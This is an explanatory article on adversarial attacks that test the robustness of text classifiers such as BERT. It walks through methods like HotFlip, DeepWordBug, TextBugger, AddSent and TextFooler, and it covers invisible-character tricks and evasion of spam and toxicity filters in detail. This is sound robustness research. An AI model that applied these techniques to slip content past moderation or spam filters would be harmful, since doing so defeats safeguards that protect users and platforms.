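# Adversarial Text Attacks as Tests of Language Model Robustness

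## What is an adversarial text example?

An adversarial text example is text that someone has altered so that a person would still give it the same label but a machine learning model gives it a different one. Researchers use these examples to test a language model's robustness, which is its ability to keep answering correctly when the wording or spelling of the input changes but the correct answer does not.

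The alteration can be as small as one letter. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a sentence from a film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, correctly labelled the sentence negative. Changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's label to positive, although the reviewer's opinion was still clearly negative. An automated search found the change, using a stricter version of an attack called TextFooler.

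The usual definition has two parts. Write F for the model, x for the original text and x_adv for the altered one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced TextFooler, require that

F(x_adv) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x_adv, x) ≥ ε

where Sim scores the similarity of the two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Morris and colleagues put this more generally. Their attack has a goal, which the altered text either achieves or doesn't, and a list of constraints C₁, …, Cₙ, each a yes-or-no test comparing x_adv with x. An altered text counts only if it achieves the goal and passes every test.

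The inequality alone is easy to satisfy. Replacing a bad review with a glowing one can change a model's answer, but then the model is right to change it. The definition therefore depends mostly on the constraints, which are a proxy for the requirement that the correct label stay the same. A program can't check that requirement directly, and the proxy sometimes fails. Morris and colleagues note that if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The attacker also has to start from a text that the model labels correctly, since otherwise a changed answer might be a correction.

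Jailbreaks, prompts that seek forbidden output from a chatbot, are a different test. *Position* (2025) points out that a jailbreak's success depends on what counts as harmful output. It does not depend on making a small change to a text that does not change the correct answer.

### Why text has no invisible change

The term comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

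minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to F(x + r) = l

with every pixel value kept between 0 and 1. Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original by eye and that the network got wrong. Many of these images also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training data.

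Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, which grows as the network's output (with parameters θ) moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that increases the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known demonstration, which turned a "panda" into a "gibbon", ε was 0.007, about the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They explained that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, these small changes all push the output the same way and add up to a shift of εmn, which can be large because an image has so many pixels.

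Neither method carries over directly to text. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) explains that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and that a sequence of words has no gradient to follow. An attacker can make a pixel 0.007 brighter but can't change the word "film" by 0.007. Neural networks convert words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and an attacker can compute gradients on those. But a step in the space of embeddings can end at a point that matches no word, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. Counting the changed words doesn't give a usable distance either. In *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe that two edits of equal size can produce a near-synonym in one case and the opposite meaning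 in the other.

Readers can also see the change, except when the altered text looks identical on a screen. This can happen because computers store text as numeric codes, and different codes can display the same way. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploited this with zero-width characters, which take up no space, and with look-alike letters from other alphabets. One such change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable systems, and three broke most of them. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, sent altered text messages between real phones and found that both invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact and displayed normally on Android and iPhone. Control characters that reverse the order in which text displays did not survive sending. These changes are invisible in a narrower sense than changes to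 images, because the codes still differ. Software can therefore find the odd characters and remove them, so Boucher and colleagues recommend cleaning inputs.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. The later image papers showed that deep neural networks have the same weakness and introduced the name "adversarial example."

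### Four kinds of constraint

Text attacks use several partial checks because they have no single distance to rely on. Morris and colleagues sort these checks, or constraints, into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Each altered line in the table breaks the constraint beside it.

| Constraint | What it requires | An alteration that breaks it |
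|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The altered text means the same as the original | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect tampering | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

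The last line is grammatical enough and keeps the meaning, but "gonna" is centuries too late for Shakespeare.

The constraints that matter depend on who is attacking and why. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs to keep the essay grammatical. Someone sharing a pirated PDF doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the readers already know the file has been tampered with and don't mind.

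Attacks fall into two broad families. Low-level (or character-level) attacks change spelling, spacing or symbols while keeping a high overlap with the original. The resulting text may look corrupt, provided a person can still read it. High-level attacks change words or sentence structure and aim for normal, fluent text with the same meaning. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to an open-source library of text attacks, makes nearly the same distinction, between visual and semantic similarity. These categories describe what an attack is meant to do, and human judges are needed to determine whether its output keeps the meaning or the grammar.

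### The tasks and the models

Much of the testing uses two tasks. One is text classification, which gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review. A common test set is MR, which contains single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The sentences average about 20 words.

In natural language inference, also called entailment, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the first sentence is "a kid with red hat is running", then "a kid is running" is entailed, "a girl is running" is neutral because the kid might be a boy, and "nobody is running" is a contradiction. Jin and colleagues use the entailed and neutral examples to show that an attacker must choose word swaps carefully in this task.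 Swapping "kid" for "girl" would barely matter in a film review, but here it changes the correct answer from entailment to neutral, so a model that made the same change would be right. The standard datasets are SNLI, with 570,000 pairs based on image captions, and MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs from more varied sources such as fiction, transcribed speech and government reports.

The usual targets are BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook that keeps BERT's basic design but trains it for longer on more text. Both are pretrained, meaning they first learn general patterns of language by filling in missing words across a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune a copy by training it further on labelled examples of one task. The version of BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. A copy fine-tuned on film reviews reads a sentence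 and returns a score for each label. It can't chat or follow instructions, so a prompt can't be used to warn it about typing errors.

Before text reaches such a model, a subword tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, while rarer ones are split into several pieces. Even a small misspelling can therefore turn a word that appeared thousands of times in the training data into a sequence of pieces that rarely appeared together there. Unusual characters make the problem worse. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, describes how look-alike and invisible characters fall outside the model's vocabulary, so the affected words become either an "unknown" placeholder or the wrong pieces.

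### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model describes what an attacker can see, what they can do and what they want. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For text attacks, the main distinction is how much the attacker knows.

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, which show directly which words the answer depends on most. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. In Jin and colleagues' setting, for example, the attacker can submit any text and get back the predicted label with its confidence scores, but knows nothing about the model's design or training data. Each submission is called a query, and the number of queries matters because a real service may charge for them, limit them or detect them. An attacker who can't send many queries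 can instead build adversarial examples against a surrogate model and hope that they also work on the real target. The degree to which they do is called transferability.

White-box attacks suit worst-case testing, and black-box attacks come closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial system. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for and roughly what it responds to. For example, a spammer who has never seen a filter's parameters still knows that it filters messages by their words.

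Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, which makes it harder. Zhang and colleagues note that the two goals are the same when there are only two labels. For example, a negative review can only be misclassified as positive. The goals differ in natural language inference, where a pair labelled as entailment can be misclassified as neutral or contradiction.

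### Measuring an attack

Two measures are common, and papers often report only one. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test items that the model still gets right after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct items that the attack turns into errors. Items the model got wrong before the attack lower its after-attack accuracy but are excluded from the attack success rate.

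TextAttack gives the example of a misspelling attack on an older type of neural network, using 200 film reviews. The network got 43 wrong before any attack, leaving 157 to attack. The attack succeeded on 128 of those and failed on 29. After-attack accuracy is therefore 29 out of 200, or 14.5%, and the success rate is 128 out of 157, or 81.5%.

If A is the original accuracy and A′ the after-attack accuracy, the success rate S is

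S = (A − A′) / A

and, going the other way, A′ = A × (1 − S). Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. That makes the success rate (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%, the same figure that Morris and colleagues list for TextFooler on this dataset. In whole sentences, BERT had 860 right at the start and 115 at the end, so the attack overturned 745.

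Converting an attack's success rate to accuracy under attack requires the model's original accuracy, and a success rate reported without it can mislead. If one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 18% and another's falls from 60% to 12%, the success rate is 80% for both, but the first model still gets 1.5 times as many items right under attack.

Both numbers depend on the attack as much as on the model. A failed search shows only that this search, with these constraints and this many queries, found nothing. A better search might succeed, so after-attack accuracy can overstate how robust a model is. The numbers can also understate robustness. An attacker who relaxes the constraints gets a higher success rate against the same model, but some of the extra "successes" may be sentences whose correct label changed.

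## How did the first attacks on text models work?

Researchers developed many of the basic techniques for attacking text models in 2017 and 2018, shortly before BERT became the usual target. They mostly attacked recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process a text one word or character at a time, and convolutional networks, which process it in short overlapping windows. Nearly every attack needs a way to choose where to change the text and what to put there.

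### Adding a misleading sentence

An attacker can preserve a text's meaning by leaving it unchanged and adding something to it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this with SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a run of words in the paragraph. A model called BiDAF correctly answered John Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although the new sentence gives a different player's jersey number in a different game and the correct answer is still Elway.

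Their main attack, AddSent, builds such sentences in four steps:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list covering 26 types. Here it takes "Central Park".
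3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement's English, and three more throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent tries the surviving versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random and never queries the model.

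A third attack, AddAny, builds a sequence of words without regard to grammar. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one at a time, trying 20 other common words and every word from the question in each position. It keeps whichever word most lowers the model's expected score. The result is gibberish full of words from the question, and finding it can take thousands of queries to the model.

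Jia and Liang tested models on 1,000 questions and measured F1, which gives partial credit when a model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The table gives the average F1 for the four models they studied most closely, two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM.

| Text added to the paragraph | Models' F1 | People's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 79.5 |
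| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested |

AddSent lowered average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4 across sixteen models, including twelve that Jia and Liang had not used while designing the attack. People's scores fell too, but mostly because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a question, so a careless mistake on any one of them counts. The added sentence was the source of 96.6% of the models' wrong answers, compared with 27.3% of people's.

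Jia and Liang pointed out that this weakness is the reverse of the one in image recognition. Image networks are oversensitive, because their answers change when nothing important in the image has. The reading models were "overstable" because they treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC. Most later text attacks look for oversensitivity, so a model could do well against them and still fail on AddSent.

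Retraining helped mainly against the form of attack used in training. A BiDAF model trained on AddSent-style examples scored 70.4 under the attack, up from 34.8. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) tested a more general defence, training BERT on worst-case changes to its embeddings. It reports better scores on the AddSent questions, but attributes most of the gain to better reading overall and little of it to robustness. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) adapted AddSent to RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, by replacing the fixed list of fake answers with the test's own human-written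 wrong answers.

### HotFlip: using the gradient to choose a letter

Attackers with access to a model's gradients had already tried to copy the image methods. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 attack that picked a word at random, moved its embedding in the direction that raised the loss, and substituted the word nearest to the new position. That word could be unrelated to the original.

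Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to consider only changes that end at a real character. Their method depends on how a character-level network receives its input. Each character is a "one-hot" vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, containing a 1 for the character that is there and 0s for the rest. In an alphabet of just d, m, o and p, the letter d is (1, 0, 0, 0) and p is (0, 0, 0, 1). Changing d to p therefore means adding the difference between them:

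v = (0, 0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0, 0) = (−1, 0, 0, 1)

The network's arithmetic also works for values between 0 and 1, so its loss J has a gradient with respect to these entries. The gradient covers every symbol that could stand in each position, including all the ones that don't. For a small step v, calculus gives the approximation

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v

Since v contains only a −1 for the old character a and a +1 for the new character b, the last term reduces to a subtraction:

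estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

with both derivatives taken at the position of the flip. HotFlip calculates this for every position and every possible new character, and makes the flip with the largest result.

Suppose a news classifier reads the word "mood", and the gradient at its first and last letters has the following invented values.

| Position | d | m | o | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
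| First letter (now m) | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Last letter (now d) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The best flip at the first letter is m to p, with an estimated gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Changing the last letter from d to p gives 0.7 − (−0.4) = 1.1, so HotFlip changes "mood" to "moop". If the loss was 0.5 before, it would rise to an estimated 1.6. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so that probability would fall from about 61% to about 20%. In a very similar real example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's 100th birthday moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech".

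Testing every flip directly in a 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 runs of the model, while HotFlip needs only one forward run to get the loss and one backward run to get the gradient. But a flip is a full step from 0 to 1, and the gradient only gives the slope at the starting point, so HotFlip's estimate of a flip's effect can be wrong. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) tested a slower version that uses the gradient to shortlist flips and then runs the model on those candidates. It needed an average of 3.2 flips per sentence to fool a toxic-comment classifier, compared with 4.5 for the best ordinary HotFlip they tried.

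HotFlip treats inserting or deleting a letter as a run of flips, because every later letter in the word moves one place to the right or left. Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the estimate for a run of N flips by √(2N), the length of its change vector, so that edits with more flips don't automatically score higher.

One edit is often not enough, and the best single edit may not be part of the best pair. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search. With a beam width of 10, it keeps the ten altered texts with the highest total estimated gain at each step, then computes a new gradient for each and adds another edit. Gil and colleagues' attacks needed an average of 13.8 flips with a width of 1, which is a greedy search, and 4.6 with a width of 5. Doubling the width to 10 reduced the average by only another 0.1. Nearly all of the benefit came from the roughly 15% of comments that mostly repeated profanities.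 On the rest, the attacks needed about 2.2 flips at every width.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a classifier of news stories, changing up to 10% of the characters. They rejected any edit that produced another word in the model's vocabulary, since that might change the meaning. After the edits, the classifier mislabeled more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence. Crowd workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. Training on HotFlip examples reduced the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%.

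The same formula works for whole words, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. A word swap is much more likely to change the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with very similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and left common function words unchanged. Under these rules they found just 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the film-review sentences that the model had classified correctly. Some were odd, such as a negative review that the model mislabeled after "good" was changed to "terrific".

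### Misspelling words without the gradient

A black-box attacker has to estimate each word's importance by experiment. Gao and colleagues' attack, DeepWordBug, does this in four ways. Let F be the model's score for its original prediction and x₁ … xₙ the words of the text:

- Replace-1 score: F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … unknown … xₙ), the drop when a placeholder for an unknown word replaces word i
- Temporal head score: F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the change when word i joins the words before it
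- Temporal tail score: F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ), the change when word i joins the words after it
- Combined score: the head score plus λ times the tail score, where λ is a weight the attacker sets

In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the tail score of "favorite" is the model's score for "favorite restaurant" minus its score for "restaurant" alone. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of words.

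DeepWordBug then misspells the highest-scoring words. It can swap two neighbouring letters ("Artsit" for "Artist"), substitute a letter ("Arxist"), delete one ("Artst") or insert one ("Articst"). These edits work because the word-level models of the time used a fixed dictionary. Seven letters can form about 8 billion strings, and a dictionary usually has no more than 50,000 words, so a random misspelling almost never matches another entry. The model replaces it with the same "unknown" placeholder it uses for every unfamiliar string, so it loses the word's meaning. The type of edit therefore matters far less than the choice of word. On a word-level LSTM, misspelling random words lowered accuracy by an average of 7% of its original value across eight datasets, while choosing words by the tail score lowered it by 68%. Against a character-level convolutional network, the best scoring method lowered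 accuracy by 48%.

These figures come from attacks that were allowed a generous 30 character edits per text. In the Enron spam dataset, where emails average 190 words, that means misspelling about 16% of the words. News items in another of the datasets average only about 41 words, so 30 single-letter edits could misspell nearly three-quarters of the words in an average item. One altered email includes the phrase "woulg yuo hvae an". Gao and colleagues expected most readers to understand such text but did not test this on people. The spam result is also less convincing because about 70% of the unknown words in the Enron dataset occur in spam, so any misspelling pushes the model towards calling an email spam. An ordinary autocorrect program raised accuracy under the letter-swapping attack from 14.77% to 77.34%, but accuracy with autocorrect was still only 33.67% when the attack deleted two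 letters from each chosen word.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, made the search more selective and tried it on commercial services. TextBugger first gives the model each sentence of a document separately. It discards the sentences whose label differs from the document's and starts with the one that gets the highest confidence. Within a sentence, it scores each word by deleting it and measuring the drop in confidence. It then tries five edits on the most important word. For "foolish" these might be:

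| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete a letter | folish |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh |
| Substitute a look-alike character or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Substitute a word with a similar embedding | silly |

TextBugger changes one word at a time, keeping the edit that lowers the model's confidence most. It stops when the label changes. The attack fails if an automatic similarity score between the original and altered texts falls to 0.8 or lower first. If the attacker has the model's gradients, TextBugger uses them to rank the words instead of deleting words to see which matter most.

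TextBugger succeeded on every long IMDB film review it was tested on against the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft. Against Amazon, it changed an average of 1.2% of the words, or two or three words in a review of about 216. DeepWordBug, which chooses its edits at random and could change at most 10% of the words, succeeded 68.1% of the time against Amazon and 56.3% against Microsoft. TextBugger's success rate was lower, at 60.1%, against Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the companies, which said they would fix it.

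Li and colleagues also tested the altered texts on people. Workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones, and noticed only about 30% of the edits. Here, too, spell-checking helped, reducing TextBugger's success on the IMDB reviews to between 20.8% and 32.2%, depending on the service. But TextBugger was not designed to evade a spell-checker. Li and colleagues note that an attacker who expected one could use more word substitutions, since the checker corrected fewer than 10% of these.

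### Evolving a set of synonyms

Word substitutions get past a spell-checker, but an attacker may have to find several that together change the model's prediction. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Their attack needs only the model's confidence scores.

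The attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses an operation called Perturb to replace a single word. Perturb picks the word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions. It finds the eight nearest words in an embedding space and drops any that are too far away. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites close together because opposites appear in similar sentences. TextBugger, for example, reports that "better" is a close neighbour of "worst". Alzantot and colleagues therefore used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. Perturb then uses a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, to select the four candidates that best fit the surrounding text. It tries each one on the target model and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label the attacker wants.

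The full attack works as follows:

1. Apply Perturb to the original text 60 times to make a population of 60 altered texts.
2. Score each text by the probability that the target model gives to the wrong label. This is its fitness.
3. If the model already assigns the wrong label to the fittest text, stop.
4. Otherwise, copy the fittest text into the next generation unchanged.
5. Fill the other 59 places with children. For each child, draw two parents, with fitter texts more likely to be drawn, and choose each word at random from one parent or the other. This is crossover.
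6. Apply Perturb to each child, then return to step 2. Give up after 20 generations.

Crossover can combine useful substitutions that arose in different texts, but the attack needs many queries. With four candidates for each of about 60 texts, a full run of 20 generations uses nearly 5,000 queries just to choose words.

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews, cut to 100 words each. It succeeded 97% of the time and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. In one review, it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The model's prediction changed from negative, with 78.0% confidence, to positive, with 59.8% confidence. A greedy version that used Perturb without a population succeeded 52% of the time.

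The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 SNLI entailment pairs, changing 23% of the words. It could alter only the second sentence, which averages nine words, so a successful attack usually changed about two. It also had to change the model's answer from entailment to contradiction or the reverse, and "neutral" did not count.

Twenty volunteers judged 100 of the altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They rated each altered review's similarity to its original from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23, so readers could often see a difference. Alzantot and colleagues did not run the same check on the entailment pairs, where a near-synonym is more likely to change the correct answer, so the 70% figure for those pairs is less reliable than the 97% for reviews. In their example, the first sentence describes a runner striving for the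 finish line, and the attack changes "runner" to "racer" in the second. The model switched from entailment to contradiction, which is clearly wrong, but a strict reader might hesitate between entailment and neutral.

Adding 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training data did not protect the model against new attacks, although the retrained model classified nearly all of those reviews correctly.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

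Two other groups used machine translation to produce paraphrases, because translating a sentence into another language and back often changes its wording but not its meaning. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network called SCPN on more than 50 million sentence pairs made this way using Czech. SCPN takes a sentence and a template for the grammatical structure of the output. It can turn "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure."

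Iyyer and colleagues tried ten templates on each sentence and used automatic filters to remove nonsensical results. They counted a sentence as broken if the target model got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. SCPN broke 41.8% of the sentences in a film-review test and 33.8% in an entailment test, while ordinary back-translation broke about 20% in each. SCPN generates paraphrases without using the target model, so the errors came from variety in sentence structure alone. But when crowd workers labelled 100 of its adversarial examples from each test, only about 77% kept the original label, so the rest were probably bad paraphrases.

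Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, wanted to find errors that a developer could fix. They translated sentences through Portuguese and French and kept paraphrases that changed a model's answer. To estimate whether a paraphrase x′ meant the same as the original x, they used the translation system's own probabilities:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

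Dividing by P(x|x), the probability of getting the original sentence back, makes scores comparable between sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues set the cut-off using crowd workers' judgements. Their program then generalised the successful paraphrases into search-and-replace rules, discarded those that changed the meaning too often, and selected a small set that caused many different errors. Replacing "color" with "colour" changed 2.2% of correct answers from a model that answers questions about images. Doubling the question mark changed 3% of a reading model's correct answers.

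Twenty-six experts in machine learning or language processing reviewed 20 rules for each of two tasks. On average, they accepted 17.32 of the rules for film reviews but only 8.69 of those for questions about images, so the automatic score was not reliable without human review. The accepted rules still changed 14.2% of the image model's correct answers, compared with 3.0% for rules the experts wrote themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models. The image model's error rate on sentences altered by those rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, with little change in its ordinary accuracy. These attacks were easier to defend against than the others because each rule makes the same change every time. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the retrained models only on the rules used in training.

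## How does TextFooler fool BERT?

TextFooler is a black-box attack that replaces a few influential words in a text with near-synonyms until the model's label changes. Jin and colleagues assembled it in 2019 from parts of earlier attacks. It ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the model's output, as TextBugger does, and takes replacements from embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together, as the genetic attack does. Few researchers had attacked BERT on text classification at the time, and BERT's scores on ordinary tests suggested that it might resist such attacks.

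Researchers still use TextFooler as a standard test. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) compares defences against TextFooler and two other attacks, chosen partly because the TextAttack library has little support for attacks newer than 2021. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) uses TextFooler to attack language models that review scientific papers.

### Ranking the words

Let X be a text of n words, Y its correct label and F_Y(X) the model's confidence in that label. TextFooler deletes each word wᵢ in turn and runs the model on the remaining text, X∖wᵢ. If the model still answers Y, the word's importance is the drop in confidence:

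Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)

If the deletion changes the answer to some other label Ȳ, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in that label:

Iᵢ = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Ȳ(X∖wᵢ) − F_Ȳ(X)]

The extra term moves words whose removal alone changes the model's answer towards the top of the list. With only two labels, the two confidences add up to 1, so the rise in one equals the drop in the other and the score doubles.

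TextFooler then removes stop words from the list, because replacing common function words such as "the" and "when" would usually make the sentence ungrammatical. The stop list in TextAttack's version also contains "not", "no", "never" and "without", so that version can't reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing one of these negations.

### Choosing the replacements

TextFooler works down the ranked list. For each word, it does the following:

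1. Find the 50 nearest words in the embedding space, measuring closeness by cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). Drop any word that falls below a minimum similarity δ.
2. Keep only the candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text. Turn the texts before and after the swap into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate neural network from Google, and drop the candidate if their similarity doesn't exceed a threshold ε.
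4. Run the target model on each text that is left.
5. If any of them changes the label, choose the one most similar to the original text and stop.
6. Otherwise, make the swap that lowers confidence in the correct label most, provided that it lowers it at all, and go on to the next word.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label. It is greedy, meaning it takes the best swap available at each word and never reconsiders one.

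The embeddings in step 1 are "counter-fitted". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) adjusted ordinary embeddings using 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms. In the adjusted space, perfect synonyms should have a cosine similarity of 1 and perfect antonyms 0. Jin and colleagues give δ as 0.7, but TextAttack's developers found that the released code uses 0.5, which lets in looser synonyms.

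Ranking the words takes one query for the original text and one for each word. TextFooler then makes at most 50 more queries for each word it tries to replace. The total number of queries therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

### A film review, step by step

One of Jin and colleagues' examples is a negative review from MR: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the target model, an LSTM, then labelled the review positive. The procedure is the same for BERT. The sentence and its three replacements are real, but the scores below and the rejected candidates are invented to show how the attack could have reached this result.

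Suppose that the model starts with 0.96 confidence in "negative". TextFooler deletes each of the 12 words in turn, with these results for the top four:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.42 (label changes) | 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08 |
| situations | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| totally | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| estranged | 0.87 | 0.09 |

"The", "in", "are" and "from" are stop words, which leaves eight words to attack. TextFooler starts with "contrived":

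| Word | Candidate | Confidence in "negative" | Similarity to original | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | engineered | 0.78 | 0.97 | Keep, lowest confidence |
| contrived | fabricated | 0.85 | 0.98 | Reject |
| situations | circumstances | 0.61 | 0.96 | Keep, lowest confidence |
| situations | conditions | 0.70 | 0.95 | Reject |
| totally | fully | 0.46 | 0.95 | Keep and stop |
| totally | downright | 0.38 | 0.91 | Reject |

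Both candidates for replacing "totally" lower confidence below 0.5 and change the label. When more than one candidate changes the label, TextFooler chooses the one with the highest similarity, so it picks "fully" even though "downright" lowers confidence further. Successful examples therefore tend to lie just past the model's decision boundary.

### The results

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test items from each of seven datasets. Five were for classification: MR (film reviews), IMDB (longer film reviews), Yelp reviews, AG's News (short news items on four topics) and a set of real and fake news articles. The other two, SNLI and MultiNLI, were for entailment. MultiNLI has two test sets, one "matched" to the kinds of writing in the training data and one "mismatched". For each dataset, the researchers trained BERT and two older models. The older models were a convolutional network and an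 LSTM for classification, and InferSent and ESIM, both built on recurrent networks, for entailment.

The table gives Jin and colleagues' results for BERT. The success rates follow from the two accuracy columns.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
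| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 78 |
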